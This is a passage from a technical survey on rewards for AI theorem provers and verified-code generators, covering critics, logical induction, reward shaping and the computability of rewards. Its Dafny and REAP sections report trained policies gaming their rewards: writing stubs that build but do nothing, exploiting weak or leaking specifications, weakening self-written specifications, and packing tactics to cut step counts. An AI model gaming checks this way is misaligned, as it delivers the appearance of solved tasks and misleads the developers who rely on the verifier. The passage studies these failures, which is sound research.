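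In *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the prover predicts how much money it will need to finish each goal and updates that estimate differently after a success than after a failure. A language model makes the first prediction by choosing one of seven price ranges between about 2 and 51 cents. When an attempt produces a valid plan, the new estimate is a weighted geometric mean of the prediction and the plan's cost. With equal weights, a prediction of $0.10 and a cost of $0.40 give $0.20. A failed attempt has no final cost to average, so the software raises the estimate by a fixed factor. A fuller treatment would also consider how much the failed attempt had spent, because a failure after 50 cents is stronger evidence that the goal is expensive than a failure after 5 cents.

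### What do 64 failures show?

Suppose that before any attempts there is a 70% chance that a goal is provable, and that each attempt succeeds with probability 2% if it is. All 64 attempts fail. If the goal is provable, the chance of this is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%. If it has no proof, the chance is 100%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the goal is provable is now

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.98^{64}}{0.7 \times 0.98^{64} + 0.3} \approx 0.39$$

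The next attempt has a 0.8% chance of success (39% of 2%). The probability of a proof would fall below 1% only after 270 failures, and no number of failures would bring it to zero.

The result depends heavily on the assumed success rate:

| Failures | 0.2% per attempt | 2% per attempt | 10% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 8 | 69.7% | 66.5% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 67.2% | 39.0% | 0.3% |
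| 256 | 58.3% | 1.3% | under 0.001% |

Sixty-four failed attempts barely change the probability that a goal is provable if the prover is weak, but they nearly rule out a proof if the prover is strong. The prover's success rate on a goal it has never proved is unknown, so the critic has to infer it from goals that look similar.

Success rates also vary between goals. Suppose that half of the provable goals have a success rate of 4% and the other half 0.02%. The average is still about 2%, but after 64 failures the probability that the goal is provable is 55% instead of 39%. Almost all of that 55% comes from the harder goals, which this prover would need thousands of attempts to prove. More attempts by the same prover are therefore unlikely to help, even though the goal is probably provable.

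### How much do critics help?

Recent measurements suggest that critics reduce computation more than they increase the number of problems solved. In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a Lean prover with 1.7 billion parameters and a design similar to AlphaProof's. Like AlphaProof's critic, its critic learns only from successful proofs. The prover solved 195 of the 244 miniF2F test problems, and it still solved 193 when the researchers replaced all the critic's predictions with zero. On those 193 problems, the proofs averaged 16.5 tactics with the critic and 17.4 without it.

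This test allowed up to 8,192 search simulations in each of 32 attempts, a budget large enough to make up for poor guidance. With 512 simulations per attempt, the full system solved 188 problems. The critic might matter more at this smaller budget, but the system was tested without it only at the largest budget.

Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, used an estimate to decide how long to search. Their prover first makes five attempts at a theorem. If all of them fail, a language model reads the theorem, the attempts and Lean's error messages, and estimates the chance that a further search will succeed. Theorems rated below 10% get two rounds of search, and the others get up to ten. The researchers tried the system with two models, each of which served as both prover and critic:

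| Estimated chance | Solved with Claude Haiku 5.5 | Solved with GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 2 of 23 | 1 of 29 |
| 10% to 30% | 5 of 11 | 7 of 14 |
| 30% to 60% | 9 of 11 | 14 of 17 |
| 60% or more | 11 of 13 | 14 of 18 |

The estimates separated hard theorems from easier ones quite well, although they were too low in the middle two groups. Few theorems in the lowest group were solved, partly because they had a smaller budget. But other provers spent their full budgets on the same theorems and solved at most two of them, so most were hard for every method.

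The critic reduced the cost of the search by 29% with Haiku and 21% with Luna. Without it, the prover solved one more theorem with Haiku and five more with Luna. Repeated runs of the full system differed by up to two theorems, so the loss with Haiku may be due to chance, but the loss with Luna probably isn't. At the models' low prices, the critic saved 36 cents over Luna's whole run, or about 7 cents for each theorem lost. The saving would be worth more with an expensive model.

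The critic also judged some theorems false as stated, 9 with Haiku and 12 with Luna. The prover then proved one of them. If the software had accepted the critic's opinion as a verdict, it would have discarded that theorem.

Jain and colleagues report larger gains for their cost-guided prover. On 80 competition problems, with a budget of $3 each, it solved 96.3% at an average cost of $0.95. An agent that used the same language model in one long conversation solved 80.0% at an average of $1.44. But the two systems differ in more than the cost estimates. Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to shorter conversations, since their prover works on each subgoal separately and processes less than half as much text.

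### Search, choice of problems and reward

When an estimate guides a search, a mistake wastes computation but can't make Lean accept a false theorem. If the critic overrates a goal, the prover spends too much time on it. If the critic underrates one, the prover may reach a proof late or run out of budget first. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), for example, a language model scores each proposed subgoal five times, and the prover uses the average. A subgoal can get a high score before any proof that uses it compiles, but Lean still checks every complete proof.

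An estimate can also help choose training problems by favouring those that the policy proves sometimes but not always. A wrong estimate wastes attempts on hopeless statements or leaves out useful ones. An estimate that is wrongly low will go uncorrected if the software never tries the statement. AlphaProof's scheduler, which relies on past results rather than on the critic, avoids this by occasionally retrying undecided statements.

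If the estimate is the reward, training can reinforce the critic's errors. Suppose none of eight rollouts proves a theorem, and each is rewarded with the critic's estimate for its unfinished proof. Seven get 0.1 and one gets 0.3. The GRPO formula gives the rollout with 0.3 an advantage of +2.65, the same as for the only correct proof in a group of eight. If the critic overrated that rollout, the update reinforces whatever caused the overestimate.

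A critic could give a false lemma a high estimate of provability. Suppose the theorem is that n³ − n is divisible by 3 for every whole number n, and the policy introduces the lemma that n is divisible by 3, from which the theorem follows at once. Lean allows this as long as the lemma remains an open goal. The lemma is false for n = 1, but a critic trained on successful proofs may have learned that short divisibility goals are usually easy. During search, the prover would waste some time on the lemma, but during training the policy would earn a reward for writing it and might learn to add false lemmas to other proofs.

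Searching for disproofs can expose some of these mistakes. *Aristotle*'s search can try to prove the negation of any single goal, and a disproof of the lemma would justify a reward of 0. But a false lemma that is hard to disprove would keep its high estimate.

No published experiment seems to have compared the same provability estimate in all three roles. The closest evidence about rewards comes from the EPFL experiment described earlier, in which models that predicted Lean's verdicts accepted a growing share of invalid proofs as training went on. The researchers could measure this because Lean can check finished proofs. To test an estimate for an unfinished proof, they would have had to search for a completion, and a failed search would not have shown that the estimate was wrong.

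The *REAP* experiment shows how a policy can adapt to a measure of progress. Wang and colleagues count each tactic as one step, however much work it does. In the last stage of training, the average proof shrank from 11.2 steps to 5.2, but the median length of a tactic grew from 23 characters to 66 and the median time to run one from 15 to 43 milliseconds. The policy had learned to pack several operations into one step. Wang and colleagues see this partly as useful, because it shortens the search, and partly as a way to lower the step count without doing less work. That stage also used a larger search budget and, in its later part, kept only the proofs with the fewest steps for each theorem, so several changes may have contributed. Lean checked all the proofs, so they were valid.

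Some training methods use an estimate to reward progress but limit how much the estimate affects the final goal. Kim and Yun relate their tactic rewards to one such method, potential-based shaping, which the next section explains.

### Logical induction

A theory of estimates for undecided statements needs a standard for judging which probabilities are better before any verdict arrives. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provides one using an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price each day is the probability the algorithm then assigns to the sentence. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly lists everything that follows from the axioms.

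The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time (reasonably fast) can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such prices.

Suppose a simple rule generates an endless list of provable sentences, each with a very long proof, and the market keeps pricing new ones at 80 cents. A trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy the next. The trader would never risk more than 80 cents, and its total profit would grow without limit, by 20 cents per share. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price such sentences near $1, possibly long before their proofs appear. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as outpacing the underlying deductive process.

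In the limit, the prices satisfy the laws of probability. For example, if φ implies ψ, the limiting price of φ is no higher than that of ψ. The price of a provable sentence converges to $1, and that of a disprovable sentence to $0.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts logical induction with a simpler market that pays only when someone proves a sentence. In the simpler market, shares in an independent sentence, such as the continuum hypothesis, would be worthless, and so would shares in its negation. Logical induction instead values a trader's shares under every assignment of truth values that fits what the theorem prover has listed so far. Under each assignment, one share of a sentence and one share of its negation are together worth $1. If the two cost 40 and 30 cents, a trader could buy both and be sure of a profit. Their prices must therefore approach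 a total of $1, even if neither sentence has a proof.

These prices estimate truth, while the reward for a prover depends on provability. A logical inductor can also price the sentence "φ has a proof", but the limiting price stays above zero even if φ has no proof. A sentence's limiting price is zero only if the axioms disprove it, and disproving "φ has a proof" means proving that φ is unprovable. Such a proof would also show that the axioms are consistent, because inconsistent axioms prove everything. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this strength cannot prove their own consistency. For the price to approach zero, the market would need stronger axioms than the prover's.

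The guarantees also give no usable bound on the error at a particular time. A market could set absurd prices for its first million days and then switch to those of a logical inductor. Traders could make only a limited profit in a million days, so the sequence would still meet the condition. As with a limit-computable value, an observer can't tell from a price whether it has settled.

No program could supply such a signal. Suppose we could compute, for every sentence, a day from which the sentence's price stays within 25 cents of its final value. We could then write a program H that reads the price on that day and outputs "yes" if it is above 50 cents and "no" otherwise. H would always stop and would be right about every sentence that the axioms prove or disprove.

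A version of the halting problem argument rules out H. Let D be a program that outputs 1 if H answers "yes" to the sentence "D outputs 0", and 0 if H answers "no". D always stops, so its output can be proved from the axioms, but H is wrong about it. The program that computes the day therefore cannot exist.

The algorithm is also far too slow to guide a real prover. A prover's estimate is easier to test if it predicts success within a fixed budget, because every such search ends with a result. In the *VERITAS* experiment, the prover solved 23 of the 28 theorems with estimates between 30% and 60%, counting both models. Suppose a trader had bought a share in each theorem at the estimated price, and each share paid $1 if the prover succeeded. The trader would have paid at most $16.80 and received $23, a profit of at least $6.20. The profit shows that the estimates were too low, and a developer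 could raise them. By contrast, a bet that a theorem has no proof might never pay out, even if it was right.

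## How is partial progress rewarded?

With a pass-or-fail reward, a Lean proof that fails at its last tactic earns the same 0 as a text that Lean can't even parse. If every attempt in a group fails, the policy learns nothing from any of them. Tan gives a formula for how often a group is useful. If each of K attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the group contains both passes and failures with probability

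$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

When a policy attempts a theorem eight times, the chance of getting both successes and failures is about 99% if it proves the theorem in half of its attempts, 15% if it does so in 2%, and 0.8% if it does so in 0.1%. On the hardest theorems almost all the computation is wasted, so some training systems also reward partial progress.

### What failed attempts reveal

A verifier usually reports more than its verdict. Lean gives the position of each error, so the training software can identify which tactics Lean accepted before the first error and which subgoals the proof closed. Dafny reports whether a program parses and compiles, and which logical conditions the SMT solver could not prove.

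None of this shows that the attempt can be completed. Suppose the goal is "2 = 3 or 2 = 2". The tactic `left` commits the proof to the first option, and Lean accepts it because proving either option is enough. The remaining goal is then 2 = 3, which has no proof, even though the original goal was provable. Whether a partial proof can be completed is itself a question of provability, so it is only semi-decidable.

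Partial success can be just as misleading for programs. A function that returns its input unchanged does no sorting, yet it meets half of the sorting specification because its output is a permutation of the input.

### Scores for single tactics

Kim and Yun score every tactic in a proof. If Lean accepts the whole proof, each tactic scores 1. If not, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1. The later tactics count as errors even if Lean accepts them, because the model writes from left to right, so they build on a step that doesn't work.

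The software subtracts the group's pass rate from each score and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. This token is usually the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, which largely determines what the proof has to do next. Kim and Yun used groups of four, which gives these advantages:

| Token | One proof of four passes | No proof passes |
|---|---|---|
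| Start of a tactic in a passing proof | +2.48 | none |
| Start of a tactic before the first error | −0.88 | −0.05 |
| Start of a tactic from the first error on | −0.93 | −0.10 |
| Any other token in a failed proof | −0.58 | 0 |

An accepted tactic in a failed proof still gets a negative advantage, only 0.05 higher than a rejected tactic's. Even when no proof passes, the method penalizes every tactic slightly. The penalty shared by all tactics cancels out on average, as a critic's constant prediction does, leaving a slight preference for tactics that Lean accepts. The policy learns this preference even from false statements, where no accepted tactic can lead to a proof.

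Kim and Yun describe a failure that their scores don't capture. A problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all functions f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. This failed because `omega` can't handle a goal about an unknown function. The nine substitutions got the milder score because each was valid, although together they made no real progress.

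The main experiment trained the prover STP-Lean on 10,000 statements. Kim and Yun compared the combined method with training on whole-proof verdicts alone and on tactic scores alone. The table gives the share of problems solved with 32 or 64 attempts each, with standard deviations:

| Training | miniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 17.2% ± 0 | 19.1% ± 0.4 |
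| Verdicts only | 57.9% ± 0.5 | 17.4% ± 0.6 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% ± 0.6 | 18.3% ± 0 | 17.9% ± 0.8 |
| Both | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 18.6% ± 0.3 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |

On miniF2F, adding tactic scores to the verdicts gained 1.3 percentage points, or about three of the 244 problems, which is between two and three times the reported deviation. On ProofNet with 64 attempts, there was no gain, and none of the trained models beat the untrained one. With a second prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the combined method solved 57.8% of miniF2F with 64 attempts, and training on verdicts alone solved 57.4%, each with a deviation of 0.4. The deviations seem to come from repeated evaluations of one trained model, so they would not include variation between training runs.

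Changing details of the method affected the miniF2F result about as much as using the method at all. Crediting all of a tactic's tokens instead of only the first gave 57.8%, and dropping the first-error rule gave 58.2%. When every tactic in a failed proof scored −0.1, so that accepted tactics got no partial credit, the result was 58.7% ± 0.8. With 32 attempts, this version did slightly better than the original (57.7% against 57.1%), though it did worse on ProofNet. The experiments therefore give some evidence that scoring tactics helps, but little that the gain comes from recognising partial progress.

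### Potential-based shaping

Kim and Yun interpret their scores as a rough version of potential-based shaping, which adds rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. Poorly designed bonuses can change the best policy. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalized for moving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. A prover that earned a bonus for every accepted tactic could similarly prove 1 = 1 over and over.

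In potential-based shaping, a function Φ assigns a number, the potential, to every state, which in theorem proving is a partial proof. A step from state s to state s′ earns the additional reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Progress raises the potential and earns a bonus, and losing the progress costs the same amount again. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total for an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

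$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the final potential is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term is the same for every attempt at the same statement, so it can't change which attempt is better.

For example, suppose γ is 1 and the starting potential is 0.3. One attempt goes through potentials of 0.6 and 0.9 and finishes the proof, with additional rewards of +0.3, +0.3 and −0.9. Another goes through 0.6 and 0.2 and fails, with additional rewards of +0.3, −0.4 and −0.2. The additional rewards sum to −0.3 in both attempts. Adding the reward for the verdict gives totals of 0.7 and −0.3, which differ by 1, as they would without shaping.

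Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such rewards never change the best policy, and that no other form of added reward, apart from rescaling the original reward, guarantees this for every problem. Giving a bonus only once for reaching a milestone prevents the circling in the bicycle example, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still change which attempts are preferable.

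The guarantee fails if attempts can end in states with different potentials. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits Grześ with the usual remedy of setting every final state's potential to 0. Suppose instead that a policy can stop at an unfinished proof and keep the proof's potential of 0.6, while finished proofs and errors have a potential of 0. Continuing then increases the expected return only if the chance of finishing is above 60%.

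The potential must also be the same function for all attempts. Kim and Yun show that the scores along any one proof can be written as differences of some potential, but this is true of any list of numbers. In their method, the same opening tactics score 1 in a proof that later passes and −0.05 in one that later fails, so no single potential fits both. They claim no guarantee for the method. The classical result also assumes a fixed potential, but a learned one changes because value estimates improve during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

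With GRPO, correct shaping has no effect if the software adds up each rollout's rewards and compares the totals. With γ = 1, every total in the group shifts by −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the mean removes the shift. The policy still learns nothing from a group of eight failures. Shaping can have an effect only if the software credits each step separately. If a step's credit includes all the rewards that follow it, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the credit of every tactic the policy could try in state s. This can reduce noise, but on average it leaves the update unchanged. If a step's credit is only the immediate change in potential, the policy can learn from failed attempts, but any error in the potential becomes an error in the update. Kim and Yun also score each tactic separately. When they added up later rewards instead, the miniF2F result fell to 57.5%.

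According to Klassen, the best potential is the highest expected reward that any policy could earn from each state. For a prover with no limit on time or length, that value is 1 if the partial proof can be completed and 0 if it can't. The tactic `left` in the example above would immediately reduce the reward by 1, while a tactic that kept the goal provable would leave the reward unchanged. But no program can compute this potential, because provability is undecidable.

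A practical potential therefore has to be an estimate of provability, with the weaknesses described in the previous section. Kim and Yun assume, in their idealised account of the method, that the chance of completing the proof never falls while Lean accepts the tactics, and that it drops to zero at the first error. But the tactic `left` can reduce that chance to zero without causing an error.

### A reward for code that builds

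Tan's first experiment on Dafny used a staged reward that gave 1 to a program that verified, 0.1 to one that built but did not verify, and 0 to anything else, including attempts to change the specification. The 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks were programming problems that others had translated into Dafny. During training, the seven-billion-parameter model's average validation reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. By the last step it had fallen to 53.9%, while the training reward had reached 75.2%, a sign of overfitting.

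These percentages are average rewards, so they can overstate the share of programs that verified. An average of 0.581 could mean that 58.1% of the programs verified and the rest earned nothing, or that 53.4% verified and the rest earned 0.1 each for building (0.534 + 0.1 × 0.466 ≈ 0.581). Before training, the share that verified could have been anything from 0 to 2.2%.

The reward of 0.1 encourages the policy to write stubs, nearly empty programs that build but do nothing useful. Suppose that a genuine attempt verifies with probability p and otherwise doesn't build. Its average reward is p, which exceeds the stub's guaranteed 0.1 only if p is above 10%. If half of the failed attempts build and so also receive 0.1, the threshold falls to about 5%. In potential-based shaping terms, a program that builds is a final state with a potential of 0.1 instead of 0.

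GRPO reinforces stubs on exactly the tasks that the policy can't yet solve. If the other seven rollouts in a group of eight don't build, a stub gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone verified program would. If one of the seven verifies, that program gets +2.63 and the stub gets −0.11. In a group of eight, a single verified program always raises the average above the stub's reward of 0.1, so a stub gets a positive advantage only when no program in its group verifies.

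Tan examined the outputs for five validation tasks at successive checkpoints and found that they became short and repetitive. Some had settled into templates that built but did not verify, as one would expect from the incentive. Five tasks are too few to show how common this was.

### Weak and leaking specifications

Many of the short programs did verify, because the specifications were very weak. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least 0, and the policy wrote a program that always returned 0. The program met the specification without solving the problem in the task description, which Tan calls specification hacking.

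Other specifications leaked the answer. A task about the remaining area of a farm included a helper function that computed ab − a − b + 1 and required the result to equal the function's value. The policy called the function. Unlike the cowbell program, this one is correct, so in that sense the reward was deserved. But the reward taught the policy to copy a name from the prompt, which won't help with a task that has no such function.

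Tan then had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks on how well the specification matched the description, how much of the solution it revealed, and how hard the task was. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks, 919 of them for training. The filter removed the worst cases but still allowed slight leakage of the solution.

Single-attempt training on the filtered tasks went much worse. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 after 120 steps, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. A policy that wrote only stubs would earn 0.1 on every task, which is close to both final averages. Tan doesn't report how many of these programs built or verified, so drift towards stubs is only a possible explanation. The share that verified was at most 9.7% and may have been far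 lower.

### Training with several attempts

In a further experiment, the policy had up to four attempts at each task. After a failure, it received the task again with its latest program and Dafny's error messages. A program that verified on the first attempt earned 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75, so success on the fourth earned 0.42. A program that built but did not verify still earned 0.1, and one that changed the specification or bypassed the verifier now earned −0.5.

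The thesis's headline result is a rise in the "verified pass rate" from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the average staged reward of the seven-billion-parameter model with one attempt, and the second is the share of tasks that a 30-billion-parameter model solved within four attempts. The larger model solved 5.4% before training and 31.1% after. Tan acknowledges that the model, training software, reward and number of attempts all changed between the two experiments, and doesn't treat the comparison as a test of error messages alone.

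Much of the early improvement was in formatting. The policy had to return its code in JSON, a structured format, and the share of its validation outputs that broke the format fell from about 70% at first to 1–2% at the end. The share of attempts that built rose from about 5% to 67%, while the share that verified rose only from 1–2% to about 10%.

The policy rarely repaired a failed program. In a sample of 320 validation episodes, it solved 90 tasks, 87 of them on the first attempt. In 800 training episodes, it failed the first attempt 558 times and recovered in only 14 of those. In 293 of the 558, its later attempts shrank to empty or almost empty code. For one task, it wrote a substantial loop whose invariant Dafny couldn't prove, then replaced the whole program with an empty body, which built but did not verify.

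The reward may have encouraged this. On the fourth attempt, a stub earns 0.1 and a successful repair earns 0.42, so a repair that might not build has a higher expected reward than a stub only if its chance of success is above about 24%. There were 14 recoveries in total, so the policy recovered in at most about 5% of the 265 episodes in which the code did not shrink. However, a real repair that was sure to build would earn at least as much as a stub, and Tan did not train a version without the reward of 0.1. The policy made at least one real repair, in a program to find the largest element of an array. On its fourth attempt, it added an invariant that the current maximum occurs in the part already searched and is at least as large as everything there, and Dafny accepted the program.

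### Credit for each proved condition

A finer scale can distinguish a stub from a nearly complete program. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the share of required conditions that the verifier can prove. The software counts these conditions before the attempt starts, so the policy can't raise its score by adding easy ones, such as the loop invariant "true". When the policy writes both code and proof, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety conditions (such as staying within array bounds) 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. If the verifier proves one of two postconditions and three of four safety conditions, the score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75)/1.5, or about 0.58.

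A program that verifies completely gets a bonus of 2, which puts it well above any partial solution. Changing the specification carries a penalty of 1 and forfeits the bonus. Assuming something that the program should prove carries a penalty of 3, which makes it worse than submitting nothing (a reward of −1.5). The policy can submit several programs in an episode of up to 20 turns, and only the best one counts. It can therefore submit a partial solution and then try something riskier, so this reward scheme has no counterpart to the 10% threshold in Tan's experiment.

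The score can still rank a wrong program above a right one. In the sorting task, with order and permutation as separate postconditions, a function that returns its input unchanged meets the permutation postcondition and gets a postcondition score of 0.5. A correct sorting program with no loop invariants may score 0 because the solver can't prove either postcondition. Ma and colleagues reduce this problem with a second model, trained only to write annotations. It replaces the annotations in each submitted program, and the software keeps the higher of the scores before and after the replacement.

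For tasks that supply correct code and ask only for annotations, the software also checks whether the policy's annotations are strong enough to prove the intermediate facts from a hidden reference proof. This measures progress towards that one proof, so a policy that found a different proof could miss some of these facts. It would still earn the bonus if the program verified.

On held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, the share that verified rose from 66.1% before training to 93.5% after. The annotation model contributed 4.8 points of the 93.5%. A pass-or-fail reward under otherwise identical settings reached 71.0%. This comparison is much better evidence for partial credit than Tan's because only the reward changed. The difference of 22.5 points is also far larger than Kim and Yun's. However, the policy started from a much higher success rate than Tan's did on the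 filtered tasks, so the result doesn't show that partial credit would help a policy that almost never succeeds.

Verification rates don't show whether the specifications were too weak, because the policy takes them as given. A separate test on bug reports from real Python projects is more informative. In that test, the policy also had to submit a repair for the project itself, and the share of repairs that passed the project's hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

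### Rewards for stronger specifications

The incentive to use weak specifications is even stronger when the policy writes them itself. In *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025), the policy receives a Dafny program and must add a specification of what the program does, along with any annotations needed to prove it. When rewarded only for code that compiled and verified, the policy learned to leave out whatever was hard to prove. More of its specifications verified as training went on, but fewer were as strong as the reference specifications.

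Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. Dafny checks two implications:

$$\text{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow \text{Pre}_{\text{new}}, \qquad \text{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (\text{Post}_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow \text{Post}_{\text{ref}})$$

The new precondition must allow every input that the reference allows, and for those inputs the new postcondition must guarantee everything that the reference guarantees. For a sorting program, a specification that requires only an output of the same length would verify but fail the postcondition check. A policy can't pass by excluding all inputs, because that would fail the precondition check. It also can't pass by writing a postcondition that is impossible to satisfy, because the program still has to verify against the new specification.

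The additional reward slightly lowered the share of specifications that verified but stopped specifications from getting weaker. Across 128 attempts per program, the trained model wrote at least one new and meaningful postcondition for about 8% of programs. On a harder benchmark of programs assembled from several functions, specifications from the largest model (14 billion parameters) verified in 14.0% of cases, up from 8.3% before reinforcement learning.

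This reward measures the quality of a specification relative to a reference, whereas Tan's 0.1 measured only whether the code built. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the references, and if a reference requires only that the result be at least 0, an equally weak specification earns the full reward. The implication checks are also one-sided because the solver can fail to prove an implication that holds, so a specification stronger than the reference can still miss the reward.

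## Which rewards can be learned from in principle?

In training, the reward comes from a check that stops when its computing budget runs out. This reward is a proxy for an intended reward that may be uncomputable, such as 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every other. Computability theory classifies intended rewards by how well a program can approximate them as its budget grows.

### Four kinds of approximation

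Let f(x) be the intended reward for x, which may be a statement or a program. Suppose that software produces an estimate of f(x) for each budget t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The classes differ in how the estimates approach f(x):

- A function is computable if we can name any precision in advance and the software stops with an estimate at least that close.
- It is lower semicomputable if the estimates converge to f(x) and never fall.
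- It is upper semicomputable if the estimates converge to f(x) and never rise.
- It is limit-computable if the estimates converge to f(x), even if they go up and down on the way.

Outside the first class, we may never know how close an estimate is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes limit-computability as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision". *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares it to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever we stop it. The answer is close to correct if the algorithm has run long enough, but we don't know how long that is.

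A function f that is both lower and upper semicomputable is computable. One sequence of estimates rises towards f(x) and another falls towards it, so a program can stop when the two are close enough. For rewards that are always 0 or 1, "computable" means decidable, "lower semicomputable" means semi-decidable and "upper semicomputable" means co-semi-decidable.

Rewards with values between 0 and 1 can be computable even when provability is undecidable. Suppose that a theorem is worth 0.99ᵏ if its shortest proof has k characters, and 0 if it has no proof. The proof `exact h.symm` has 12 characters, so if no shorter proof exists, its theorem is worth about 0.89. This reward is computable because theorems with only very long proofs are worth almost nothing. To find the reward to within 0.01, a program only has to check all texts of up to 458 characters, since a theorem that needs a longer proof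 is worth less than 0.01. But no program can always tell whether the reward is exactly 0, since that would decide provability.

### Where common rewards belong

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions by how often "for some" and "for every" alternate in them. Its first level consists of the $\Sigma_1$ and $\Pi_1$ questions from the first section. A $\Pi_2$ question has the form "for every x there is some y", a $\Sigma_2$ question has the form "there is some x such that for every y", and each further alternation adds a level. A yes-or-no question is limit-computable exactly when it is both $\Sigma_2$ and $\Pi_2$.

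| The intended reward is 1 if | Form | Class | Verdict as the budget grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| a given text proves the statement | a check that ends | decidable | final once the check ends |
| the statement has a proof | some text passes | $\Sigma_1$ | rises at most once |
| a program that always halts meets a testable specification | every input passes | $\Pi_1$ | falls at most once |
| a program halts on every input | for every input, some number of steps is enough | $\Pi_2$ | no method is eventually right about every program |
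| a programming task has a solution | for some program and every input, some number of steps is enough | $\Sigma_3$ | no method is eventually right about every task |

The first row assumes an ideal proof checker. Lean's kernel may run forever on rare proofs. With a step limit it always finishes, but it rejects a few valid proofs. In the second row, a search through all texts will eventually find a proof if one exists. In the third, every test finishes, so trying the inputs one by one will eventually find any mistake.

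In the fourth row, running the program confirms that it halts on one input, but there are infinitely many inputs. *Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard* (2014) defines the question as whether, for every starting state, the program ends after some number of steps. Kim (2024) places total correctness at the same level in *Program Synthesis is Σ₃⁰-Complete*, because a totally correct program must halt on every input.

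Kim's main result concerns the last row, whether a programming task has any solution within a given set of programs. If a device could decide total correctness, this question would become semi-decidable, because we could test the programs one by one until the device found a correct one. Like a prover, a coding model with a perfect verifier could recognise a solution but could not conclude from failed attempts that none exists. If the task requires only the right outputs on a finite list of examples, the question's class falls from $\Sigma_3$ to $\Sigma_1$.

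### Verdicts under growing budgets

Suppose that software tries candidate proofs of a lemma in a fixed order and that the first valid one is the third. With budget t, it tries the first t candidates. The provability reward is then 0 when t is less than 3 and 1 otherwise. Once the reward is 1, raising the budget can't return it to 0, because trying more candidates doesn't invalidate a proof already found.

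A reward that depends on both proofs and counterexamples can change more often. Suppose that the intended reward is 1 if the lemma has a proof and an accompanying program has no failing input. With budget t, the software also tries the first t inputs, and the program fails on the fifth:

| Budget t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma proved so far | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
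| Failing input found so far | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Provability reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Combined reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The combined reward changes at most twice. If the fifth input had passed, the reward would have stayed at 1, but we could not have known whether a later input would fail.

Some limit-computable answers have no such bound on the number of changes. Suppose a long list of programs contains at least one correct program, and a prize goes to the first program on the list that never fails a test. The provisional winner is the first program with no known failure. It can change once for each faulty program ahead of the first correct one, and nobody knows in advance how many faulty programs there are.

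Software also cannot always determine when a verdict has become final. As the first section explained, a program that could compute a sufficient budget for every statement would decide provability, which no program can do.

### Programs that halt on every input

For provability, a larger budget eventually gives the right verdict on any particular statement. For halting on every input, even this is impossible.

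A natural method with budget t is to run a program on inputs 1 to t, allow t² steps for each, and guess "always halts" if every run finishes in time. A program that takes 2ⁿ steps on input n always halts, but for every t ≥ 5 its run on input t exceeds the allowance, so the guess is wrong. An allowance of 3ᵗ steps would be enough for this program but not for one that takes 4ⁿ steps. Every computable allowance fails in this way for some program that always halts.

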